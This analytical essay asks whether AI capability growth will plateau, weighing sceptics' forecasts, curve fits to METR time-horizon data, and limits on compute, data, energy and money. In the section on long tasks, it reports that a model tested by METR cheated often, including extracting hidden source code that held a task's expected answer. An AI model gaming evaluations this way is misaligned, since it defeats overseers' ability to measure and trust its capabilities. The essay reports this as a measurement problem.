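The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. He argued that larger models still lacked real understanding, and that the regular gains from scale were only an observed pattern that might not last. He gave no date, but his title implied that AI had already reached a wall. GPT-4 came out a year later, and METR's time horizon has kept doubling. Marcus has replied that he meant reliability and truthfulness, on which models still fall short. Much of the essay is about those problems, though the title makes a broader claim.

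In October 2023, Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were reasons to think the technology behind GPT-4 had reached a plateau. He did not expect GPT-5 to be much better, though he admitted he might be wrong. GPT-5 appeared 29 months after GPT-4, with a time horizon about 34 times as long. That is about five doublings, or one every 5.7 months, so on this measure progress was faster than the long-run trend.

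Many people were disappointed when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote a New Yorker article titled "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" Anyone who predicted that AI would stay at about that level was soon proved wrong. By November 2026, the best models could do week-long tasks, which are roughly 17 times as long as GPT-5's time horizon. METR's change of tasks is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

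### Whether larger training runs stalled in 2024

The reports of late 2024 about trouble at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google concerned pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting text, rather than AI as a whole. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, seemed to confirm predictions that AI would stall. The following month, Thane Ruthenis wrote in *A Bear Case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the model was only subtly better than GPT-4 and had reportedly fallen short of OpenAI's expectations. OpenAI then focused on reasoning models.

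However, GPT-4.5's small improvement over GPT-4 did not necessarily mean that progress had stalled. Ruthenis treats a full step in OpenAI's version numbers, such as from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as roughly a hundredfold increase in computing power, so GPT-4.5 would have used about ten times as much as GPT-4. If capability rises with the logarithm of computing power, a tenfold increase should give only half the improvement of a hundredfold one. People who compared GPT-4.5's improvement with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have been disappointed even if pretraining was working as well as ever.

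A company will also move money from pretraining to reasoning training if a dollar spent on reasoning training improves a model more, even if pretraining still works. Developers' change of direction therefore shows that pretraining had become the worse investment, but not that its gains had stopped. Even Ruthenis, whose post was pessimistic, expected those gains to continue.

### Two forecasts to check line by line

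*A Bear Case* is more useful than most sceptical essays because it makes many separate claims. Ruthenis argued that no known method would lead to AGI, and that models would keep improving on tests but the gains would have less and less to do with general intelligence. The essay also predicted that agents would still lose their way in long tasks, because they mostly applied patterns from their training data. The table compares some of the claims with the evidence so far.

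| Claim in March 2025 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Too early. The best score was about 41% then and 94% by September 2026 |
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 less than GPT-4.5 did on GPT-4 | Unclear. The claim was about a much larger GPT-4, and OpenAI released a reasoning model |
| Reasoning training won't help much where answers are hard to check | Partly supported. Models did poorly on Epoch AI's office work and at designing evaluations for METR |
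| Models are making little progress at staying on target in long tasks | Wrong for software, where they now finish week-long tasks |
| Reports of AI innovating by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in at least one case, the Navier–Stokes problem |
| Present methods will not produce AGI | Undecided |

Although a pessimist, Ruthenis was too optimistic about FrontierMath, but considered the test fairly easy and thought success on it would mean little. Ruthenis also wrote that the other predictions might no longer hold if AI "solved" mathematics. AI has since solved a famous problem, but the post doesn't define "solved", so readers can disagree about whether this exception applies.

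One commenter complained that the events Ruthenis would accept as disproof amounted to AGI. Another defended the list, because people have often assumed that a task required general intelligence and then watched a narrow program do it. The strict tests keep Ruthenis from changing position too easily, but they also mean that the main claim could not be proven wrong until very late.

Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) came closer to forecasting a plateau. Lunt expects that by the end of 2027 people will broadly acknowledge that language models are levelling off and will be discussing what should replace them. This is because Lunt considers language models good only at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and arithmetic, and not at "deep" thinking, which makes new connections.

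Part of Lunt's argument concerns the models' structure. GPT-3 passes information through 96 layers to produce each token, a word or piece of a word, so it can't directly answer a question that needs many more sequential steps. Lunt's example is a number puzzle called the Collatz problem. The solver starts with 27, halves the number if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until reaching 1, which takes 111 steps. A model can get around the limit by writing out each step, but Lunt calls this a hack because the model supposedly keeps only the written words each time it produces a new one.

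That overstates the problem, because these models can draw on their stored internal results for earlier words as well as on the words themselves. They still can't send the output of the last layer back to the first without outputting text. This limit on steps per token is real, but it doesn't establish where capability will level off. Lunt acknowledges that the predictions are guesses based on experience as a programmer.

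A year before the deadline, models already stay on well-specified tasks much longer, as Lunt predicted. The Navier–Stokes solution counts against Lunt's prediction that AI would make no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. The prediction about levelling off is still open. Because it concerns what people will believe, it could come true while models were still improving, as the reaction to GPT-5 showed, or fail because nobody had yet noticed a real plateau.

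### The defence that one method did stall

Sceptics can reply that they were right about training ever larger models on text, and that AI kept improving because developers added reasoning training and tools such as programs that run code. This defence supports Sutskever's remark well, since he was talking about pretraining. It also partly supports Gates, who was judging the technology of GPT-4 before reasoning models existed.

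This defence works less well for Marcus, whose title was about deep learning, since reasoning models are also deep learning. But he had recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods, and a model that writes and runs a program does something of that kind. Ruthenis can't use the defence, because *A Bear Case* explicitly covers reasoning training and predicts that it will not generalise far. Lunt can't use it either, because he wrote after reasoning models had arrived.

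Even a critic who was right about the limits of one method could be wrong about the larger question of whether a successor would arrive in time. Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules, and the critics of 2024 may have been right about pretraining, but other methods followed in both cases. That took decades after Dreyfus's criticism, whereas in 2024 reasoning models arrived before progress had visibly slowed.

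### Counting the predictions

The table scores each prediction by its own wording. Drew McDermott is not in it, because he considered an AI winter unlikely.

| Prediction | What would stall | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Digital computers' abilities | Soon | Wrong |
| Lighthill, 1973 | No general learning systems | Until 2000 | Right |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Funding for general AI | Within 25 years | Right in Britain, partly because of him |
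| Schank, 1984 | Funding | No date | Right |
| Pesenti, December 2019 | Growth through more computing | Already begun | Wrong |
| Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning | Already begun | Wrong as titled |
| Gates, 2023 | GPT models | By GPT-5 | Wrong |
| Insiders, late 2024 | Pretraining | Already begun | Disputed |
| Critics of GPT-5, 2025 | AI in general | Already begun | Wrong so far |
| *A Bear Case*, 2025 | Progress towards AGI | Into the 2030s | Undecided |
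| Lunt, 2025 | Language models | By the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

Both funding predictions came true. Lighthill's forecast about general systems did too, but it was compatible with steady progress elsewhere. The five clear failures were all predictions that capability would stop rising or had already stopped.

Five failures are too few to show that such predictions are nearly always wrong. Even if each had an independent 45% chance of being right, all five would fail about one time in 20. Four of them were also about the same rise in capability since 2019, so they are not independent. For example, if AI had levelled off in 2023, Gates would have been right and Marcus would have looked far-sighted.

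People also remember some predictions more than others. In 1963 Anthony Oettinger, who had built one of the first mechanical dictionaries, called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim", and Dreyfus quotes him in support. Such translation did not become common for about half a century, so Oettinger's was one of the better predictions that AI would stall, but it is much less famous than Dreyfus's. Overoptimistic forecasts are also forgotten. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not. A fair comparison of sceptics with optimists would have to include forgotten forecasts like these.

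## Curves fitted to measured AI capability

Most critics who predicted a stall based their arguments on how AI systems work. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, used measurements instead. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they found that an S-curve was a better fit for the data METR had used to conclude that AI capability was growing exponentially. They estimated in February 2026 that growth had passed its inflection point eight months earlier.

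### Two curves through the same points

METR's trend comes from the formula

log h = β₀ + β₁ · d,

where h is an AI model's time horizon, d is its release date, and β₀ and β₁ are constants. A straight line in log h means exponential growth in h. METR's seven-month doubling time comes from the slope of this line, which accounts for 98% of the variation in log h. METR also tried steady growth in h itself and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and both fitted much worse.

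METR gives two reasons for not using a logistic curve. It has seen no sign of growth slowing, and small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. The second reason is sound. The first shows that a logistic curve is unnecessary but doesn't rule one out.

Ge and colleagues used the formula

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and date. They fitted it to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and the inflection point came out at 6 June 2025.

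That date also implies a ceiling, since a logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. METR had measured 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The curve must therefore have passed through roughly 100 minutes in June, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes.

### Multiplying two abilities

Ge and colleagues accepted that data alone could not rule out either curve, so they also proposed an explanation for a slowdown. They divided AI capability into base ability, which comes mainly from pretraining, and reasoning, which developers have trained explicitly only since OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Their second formula multiplies the two:

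h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning).

Base ability and reasoning each follow an S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Reasoning counts as zero for models without it. Multiplying the two makes sense if reasoning is useless without a good base model but greatly improves one that is already good. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

They also proved a theorem about a simplified case, the product of any number of equally steep S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Suppose three abilities follow such curves and each doubles every year at first. Their product grows eightfold a year. After the first ability levels off, the product grows fourfold a year. After the second, it doubles each year, and after the third it stops growing. The product of several S-curves can therefore grow very fast for a long time and still level off.

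The theorem assumes a fixed number of abilities. If developers keep adding new ones, growth does not have to end. Ge and colleagues leave it to specialists to judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is likely, so the theorem does not help estimate the chance that such a breakthrough will arrive in time.

In the simplified case the growth rate can only fall, as it does on a single logistic curve. But METR's trend had been getting steeper: according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time on its original tasks was 196 days for all models since 2019, 165 days for those since 2023 and 109 days for those since 2024. The two-part formula can match such a speed-up because, with the 1 inside the brackets, reasoning adds almost nothing until γ₂ · reasoning gets close to 1, and then raises the total quickly. The two-part formula is therefore a more plausible account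 of the data than the single S-curve, even though the S-curve had a much smaller error.

### What an error of 27 leaves out

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, which is the average of

(predicted time horizon − measured time horizon)²,

with both in minutes. The single S-curve scored 27, the two-part formula 204 and METR's exponential 340. All three scores are in-sample, meaning that the curves were scored on the same models used to fit them. A formula with more adjustable constants has an advantage in such a test, and the single S-curve has three to the exponential's two.

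Using minutes instead of their logarithm matters more. Suppose we fit two curves to the time horizons of three AI models, which are 4, 40 and 160 minutes.

| | First model | Second model | Third model | Mean squared error in minutes | Mean squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 4 | 40 | 160 | | |
| Curve A | 4 | 40 | 200 | 533 | 0.03 |
| Curve B | 12 | 40 | 165 | 30 | 0.84 |

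Curve A is exactly right for two models and 25% too high for another. Curve B is off by a factor of three on the first model but close on the last. B's error is 1/18 of A's when measured in minutes, but 24 times A's when measured in doublings (base-2 logarithms).

The same thing happens with the real data. An error of 27 corresponds to a typical miss of about 5 minutes, which is trivial next to GPT-5.1 Codex Max's time horizon of 173 minutes but as long as GPT-4's. METR's exponential would score 340 if it matched 14 of the 15 models perfectly and missed the other by 71 minutes. The comparison therefore depends mostly on a few models from 2025.

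Logarithms suit this question better because a slowdown is a change in the growth rate, which is the slope of the logarithm of the time horizon. METR's uncertainty is also roughly proportional to the time horizon. Its 95% interval for GPT-5.1 Codex Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes, a little more than a factor of two either way.

METR fitted its line to log h, while Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to h and then scored both curves on h. They also tried the two-part formula with exponentials in place of the S-curves, and it scored 2,875. That formula becomes METR's exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so the best version of it would score about 340 or lower. It did more than eight times worse because they had fitted it to success rates on individual tasks, not to time horizons. The scores therefore reflect how each curve was fitted as well as whether it has the right shape. Ge and colleagues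 acknowledge that such comparisons are unfair.

There is little evidence for the apparent slowdown. The time horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November, a doubling time of about eight months. If the later model's true time horizon were at the top of METR's interval, the doubling time would be about three and a half months, and if it were at the bottom, the time horizon would have fallen.

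### The models that came next

Later models provide a better test because nobody used them to fit the curves. METR had added one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to its chart seven weeks before the paper appeared, with an estimated time horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks, but it was not among the 15 models used in the fit. The interval around that estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone did not rule out a ceiling of 200 minutes.

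The table compares newer measurements with two exponentials that start from GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the last model in the paper's data. One doubles every seven months, METR's long-run rate, and the other doubles every 109 days (about 3.6 months), the rate METR had found for models since 2024. The single S-curve never rises above about 3.3 hours.

| AI model | Date | Measured time horizon | 95% interval | Seven-month doubling | 3.6-month doubling |
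|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 | 2.9 hours | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 | 3.7 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 | 4.3 hours | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 | 5.9 hours | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 40 hours | Not available | 9.5 hours | 29 hours |

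Some new models fell short of the record. Smith, on the news site gentic.news, reports about 5.7 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which is still well above the S-curve's ceiling.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes although the model had not changed. Correcting the S-curve's ceiling by the same 55% raises it to about 5.2 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 is almost exactly at the corrected ceiling, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts just above it. The whole interval for Claude Mythos Preview is well above it, so the single S-curve had clearly failed by March.

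The two-part formula is harder to judge. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so the models of that spring, which exceeded both, provide little evidence for one over the other. The formula projected that reasoning would reach half of its ceiling in June 2026. If base ability had nearly stopped growing by then, the total time horizon should level off at about twice its June value, which is roughly 12 hours on the seven-month trend, or 19 after the same 55% correction. A time horizon of 40 hours is far above this, though METR measured it on a different set of tasks and the estimate of the ceiling is rough.

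Forecasts from METR's long-run trend were also too low. Those from the 3.6-month doubling time were the most accurate, though they were still too low for most of the models. Farmer and Lafond had found that cost forecasts improve with more past data, but here the most recent two years were a better guide than all seven. Nobody could have been sure of that in advance. In January, Cotra saw that the recent pace might be faster than the long-run one, but raised a forecast for the end of 2026 only from somewhat under 20 hours to 24.

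In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander ranks the Wharton team's curve first in a "hall of fame" of misidentified S-curves, because the next model to appear was far above it. This is a fair criticism of the curve, but it is less fair to the paper, in which Ge and colleagues wanted to show that existing forecasts were fragile. They wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own", and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. However, they also wrote in the abstract that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term, and that stronger claim has not held up well.

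Ge and colleagues could now make the two-part formula match the new models by refitting it with a later inflection point or adding a third ability. Each such change would make the theory harder to test, unless they also stated in advance which future measurements would count against it.

### What ten times longer means

Both sides of the dispute assume that a tenfold increase in the time horizon means the same thing wherever it occurs. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. A simple version of METR's method assumes that

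log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t,

where p is a system's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a person, α is the system's ability, and β is the effect of task length. Each doubling of t then makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve, the same for all systems, and let the data determine its shape.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 30-minute task in this collection is barely harder for an AI system than a 2-minute one, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

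To check the new method, they repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families, fitted the formulas to the rest, and predicted success on the tasks set aside. The flexible curve did better than the simpler version on all 12 scores. Most of the gain came from systems of GPT-4's generation, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the estimates for the strongest systems barely changed.

Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential trend. After rescaling, the ability scores from their own formula were almost identical to METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale. METR's straight line therefore seems to track ability on these tasks even where the conversion of ability into minutes is wrong.

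A small gain in ability can make the time horizon leap where longer tasks are hardly more difficult. Where difficulty rises steeply with length, the time horizon can almost stop growing while ability rises as fast as before. The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, so how difficulty changes with length beyond that is unknown. If the time horizon seemed to level off at 200 hours, researchers would have to check whether AI progress had slowed or whether tasks of that length were unusually hard.

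The human task times are uncertain too. In the original analysis, METR treated each time as exact, even if only a few people had completed the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in these times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

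The trend is much more robust than the level. If every human time is wrong by the same factor c, log h becomes log h + log c for every model, so the line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. A ceiling moves by the full factor, so these errors affect a forecast of where growth will stop more than a forecast of how fast it will go. Errors that grow with task length would also change the slope. For example, if more skilled people did METR's longer tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

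### When the long tasks ran out

On 8 May 2026, METR added the last model to its old chart, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. By then, the test had too few hard tasks to measure the newest models well. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR (2026) had already warned in its February progress report that even the enlarged collection was nearly exhausted. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer.

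With so few long tasks, a single result can change the estimate considerably. A model that completes two of five such tasks has a success rate of 40%, which suggests a time horizon below their typical length, but one more success would raise the rate to 60% and suggest a time horizon above it. METR's fitted curve also uses the shorter tasks, but a strong model completes nearly all of those, so they give little indication of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Human completion times are also least reliable for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

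Cheating made the problem worse when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model exploited flaws in the test more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The table shows how its time horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
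|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. By the first, GPT-5.6 Sol is behind Claude Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier, which could be taken as a sign of a plateau. By the third, progress is almost explosive. The shape of a curve fitted to these points would depend mostly on how cheating is scored.

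A test without enough hard tasks can also hide a real plateau. Between May and November 2026, METR could not reliably tell whether a model's time horizon was 20 hours or 60. If progress had stopped in June, the chart would not have shown it until METR added longer tasks. Those tasks made the chart useful again, but Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

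### Faster growth since 2024

Epoch AI's index, which does not depend on METR's tasks, has kept rising at the faster pace that began in 2024. It rose 20 points in the nearly 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, or about 18 points a year, and 24 points in the 15 months or so between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, or about 19 points a year. These rates are based on only three models.

The index roughly tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, so its acceleration also counts against a single logistic curve and fits the two-part formula better. The evidence so far supports Ge and colleagues' idea that new abilities can renew growth, but not their date for the next slowdown.

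Capability growth at Anthropic may have accelerated a second time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study which found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

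Progress in everyday work may be much slower than on either measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam calculated the benchmark figures from Epoch AI's index instead of using METR's measurements, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

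METR deliberately makes its tasks cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. It expects time horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. A constant gap between time horizons on METR's tasks and on real work would not affect the growth rate. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trends implied. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a slowdown, but if the difference persists, AI capability could level off in ordinary research work while METR's chart is still rising.

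## Forecasts from limits on computing power, data, energy and money

Another kind of forecast starts with the inputs that produce AI progress, mainly computing power, training data, better algorithms and research effort. The forecaster estimates when growth in each must slow and how that would affect capability. Curves fitted to time horizons don't account for what developers must buy to keep AI improving.

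Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a common version of this method:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The compute multiplier measures how efficient the training algorithms are, so it doubles when a new technique gives the same result with half as many operations. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months, which is equivalent to the multiplier growing nearly threefold a year.

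The forecaster also needs a rule for converting effective compute into capability. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the contributions of computing power and algorithms add up, so better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips.

### When fourfold growth meets the world economy

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, slightly slower than the fivefold rate that Epoch AI has estimated since 2020. Suppose also that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, which doubles it about every two years. After t years, the largest training run costs

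C · (4/1.4)^t,

where C is its cost today. The table sets C at $500 million, since the costliest runs now cost hundreds of millions.

| Years from now | Training compute multiplied by | Spending multiplied by | Cost of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $0.5 billion |
| 5 | 1,024 | 190 | $95 billion |
| 7 | 16,000 | 1,550 | $780 billion |
| 10 | 1 million | 36,000 | $18 trillion |
| 12 | 17 million | 296,000 | $148 trillion |

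The world economy produces about $120 trillion a year. On these assumptions, a single training run would cost 1% of that in 2034 and all of it in 2038, so fourfold growth has to end before then.

The starting cost has little effect on the date. If the largest run already costs $5 billion, its cost reaches the size of the world economy only about two years sooner. The price of computing matters more. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the year would be 2035, and if a dollar bought twice as much computing every year, it would be 2044.

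Developers may reach a financial limit earlier, because they have to buy or rent far more hardware than one run uses up. Stanford (2026) cites reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for about 100 days on about 25,000 chips costing $10,000 each. If such chips last four years, a run of that length uses up a fifteenth of their value. At that rate, a $95 billion run would require $1.4 trillion worth of hardware, which a developer could justify only by finding other uses for it.

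Reaching a spending limit would not by itself cause a plateau. If spending stopped growing but chips kept getting cheaper, training compute would still grow 1.4-fold a year. The effect on capability would also depend on progress in algorithms, which the table assumes have been improving threefold a year. The table also assumes that the time horizon doubles every seven months as long as compute and algorithms keep improving at their present rates.

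| After spending stops growing | Algorithms keep improving at the old rate | Algorithms slow in proportion to computing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips keep getting cheaper | Time horizon doubles every 12 months | Every 29 months |
| Chips stop getting cheaper | Every 16 months | Plateau |

Capability growth levels off in only one of the four cases. In that case, spending stops growing and chip prices stop falling at the same time, and algorithmic progress depends entirely on growth in computing power. A forecaster who has correctly calculated when the money runs out still has to answer the research question of whether algorithmic progress depends entirely on that growth.

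### How earlier input forecasts turned out

Researchers have published several forecasts of this kind, and the dates predicted in some of them have passed. Ryan Carey wrote one for AI Impacts in 2018, Neil Thompson and colleagues published another in 2020, and Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University published a third in January 2022. Later that year, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast a shortage of text, and they revised the forecast in 2024.

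| Forecast | Claim | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | Training compute cannot keep growing about tenfold a year | 2022 to 2028 | Right |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | Reducing errors on an image test to 5% would cost about $100 billion | 2025 | Never tested |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Training compute cannot keep growing about tenfold a year | 2025 at the latest | Right |
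| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | Developers will run out of high-quality text | 2026 | Too early |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | Developers will have used all public text | 2026 to 2032 | Open |

OpenAI had reported in 2018 that computing power was growing roughly tenfold a year, and Carey calculated that companies or governments could keep paying for that growth for at most three and a half to ten more years. That growth had already slowed. GPT-3, released in 2020, used about twice as much computing power as the Go program AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, whereas the old rate implied several hundred times as much.

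Lohn and Musser found that if the same trend continued, by the end of 2026 one training run would cost as much as the annual GDP of the United States. They also considered the supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many of them. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years if it had not already, and that progress would then have to come more from better algorithms.

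Both forecasts were correct that the earlier rate of growth could not continue. But growth of four- or fivefold a year was still affordable, and it was enough to produce GPT-4 and its successors. Anyone who took either forecast to mean that AI would stall would have been wrong. The superforecasters of 2022 expected spending to be nearly flat, which was a much worse forecast than saying that it could not keep growing tenfold.

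In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson and colleagues estimated how much computing power lower error rates would require. On ImageNet, a test in which a program names the object in a photograph, they found that the amount of computing had risen with about the ninth power of the improvement. Halving the error rate therefore took 2⁹, or about 500, times as much computing. They warned that progress along these lines was becoming unsustainable and that further progress would need much more efficient methods.

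The high cost of reducing errors on ImageNet did not limit what AI could do overall. No developer spent $100 billion on the test, and the best published error rates were still above 5% in 2025. The test also became less useful near that level, because a few per cent of its labels are wrong. Meanwhile, developers trained general models on enormous collections of text and images, and these models learned to recognise objects and do much else.

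The text forecasts show how an apparently fixed stock can grow. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues based their definition of high-quality text on current practice, as the lithography experts had done with lens sizes. They counted mainly books, news, scientific papers and similar sources, and expected developers to exhaust them before 2026. By 2024, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages worked about as well, and that a model could read the same text several times with little loss. Villalobos and colleagues therefore raised their estimate of usable public text to about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

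The revised date of 2028 depends on how fast training text grows. Models use computing power most efficiently when developers increase model size and training text by the same factor, so if training compute quadruples every year, the amount of text doubles every year. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A stock of 300 trillion tokens is 20 times as much, and training sets would reach that size after a little over four doublings, in 2028. With a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens, the date would be 2030.

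Even if developers use up public text on schedule, reasoning training gives them another source of training material. A model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a computer checks the answers, and the model learns from its successful attempts. This works best where a computer can check the answer, so a shortage of text could still slow progress in other areas.

The estimates of inputs in these forecasts held up better than the conclusions readers might draw from them about capability. Developers could use the same computing power differently, and they had strong reasons to look for alternatives to whatever was becoming scarce. But five forecasts are too few to give a success rate, and two of them concern the same trend.

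### What could stop scaling by 2030

In August 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI published a more detailed forecast, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* They estimated how large a training run four constraints would allow by the end of the decade. Electricity would allow a run roughly 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, chip supply about 50,000 times, data more than that, and communication delays between chips about a million times. Because all four constraints apply at once, electricity sets the limit, and they concluded that a run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's was probably feasible.

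Their electricity estimate starts from the roughly 27 megawatts used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. A run on the scale expected for 2030 would need about 5,000 times as much computing. They assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that less precise arithmetic would halve the power needed, and that training would last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need 27 × 5,000/24 megawatts, or nearly 6 gigawatts, about as much as six large nuclear reactors produce.

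Sevilla and colleagues expected a single site to have between 1 and 5 gigawatts by then, so a developer would probably have to split the run among several sites. Their range for the size of run that electricity would allow spans a factor of about a hundred, or more than three years of growth at a fourfold annual rate.

Estimates differ on whether developers are keeping to this schedule. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year would be more than fast enough. But by Poleg's tally, the cost of the most expensive training run has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4. Because chips have become cheaper, that means about 34 times as much computing in three and a half years, or 2.7-fold growth a year. If Poleg is right, growth would have to rise to about fourfold a year to reach the 2030 figure. Developers no longer publish most of the numbers needed to decide which estimate is better.

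Sevilla and colleagues forecast what developers could build, but not how capable the resulting models would be. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker forecast capability in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They assumed the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power. Since computing power and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derived that the two growth rates must be proportional. If the growth rate of computing power halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

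They applied this to OpenAI's projection of its own computing budget, which grows more slowly in later years. AI systems would then reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than the simple trend suggests. This forecast is for a severe slowdown without a plateau, and it will take years to check. It also excludes the possibility that AI will improve algorithms faster than growth in computing power would allow.

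### The AI100 panel on running short

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The 2026 panel had 12 members, including the computer scientists Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports the panel's finding that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

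This is a judgement about one way of improving AI. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's main findings in full. They include neither a date nor a probability for a slowdown, but they do include a warning that the next five years could be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. The phrase "running out of road" comes from the headline, not the panel.

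Giving a model more time to reason also only partly avoids the expense of computing. Developers can avoid paying for a larger training run, but they then pay more each time someone uses the model, because producing ten times as many words before answering takes at least ten times as much computing power.

The panel's evidence on money may matter more for a plateau. The panel found no sign of AI's economic effects in national statistics or companies' returns, and concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". Spending therefore depends partly on investors' confidence in future profits, which can change much faster than the supply of chips or power. Investors with that confidence can fund larger training runs for years, so the finding does not show that spending is about to fall.

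Local opposition is another limit that an engineer could miss. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the first week of November 2026. Developers can build elsewhere, but a calculation of how much electricity power companies could supply does not show how much residents will let a data centre use.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

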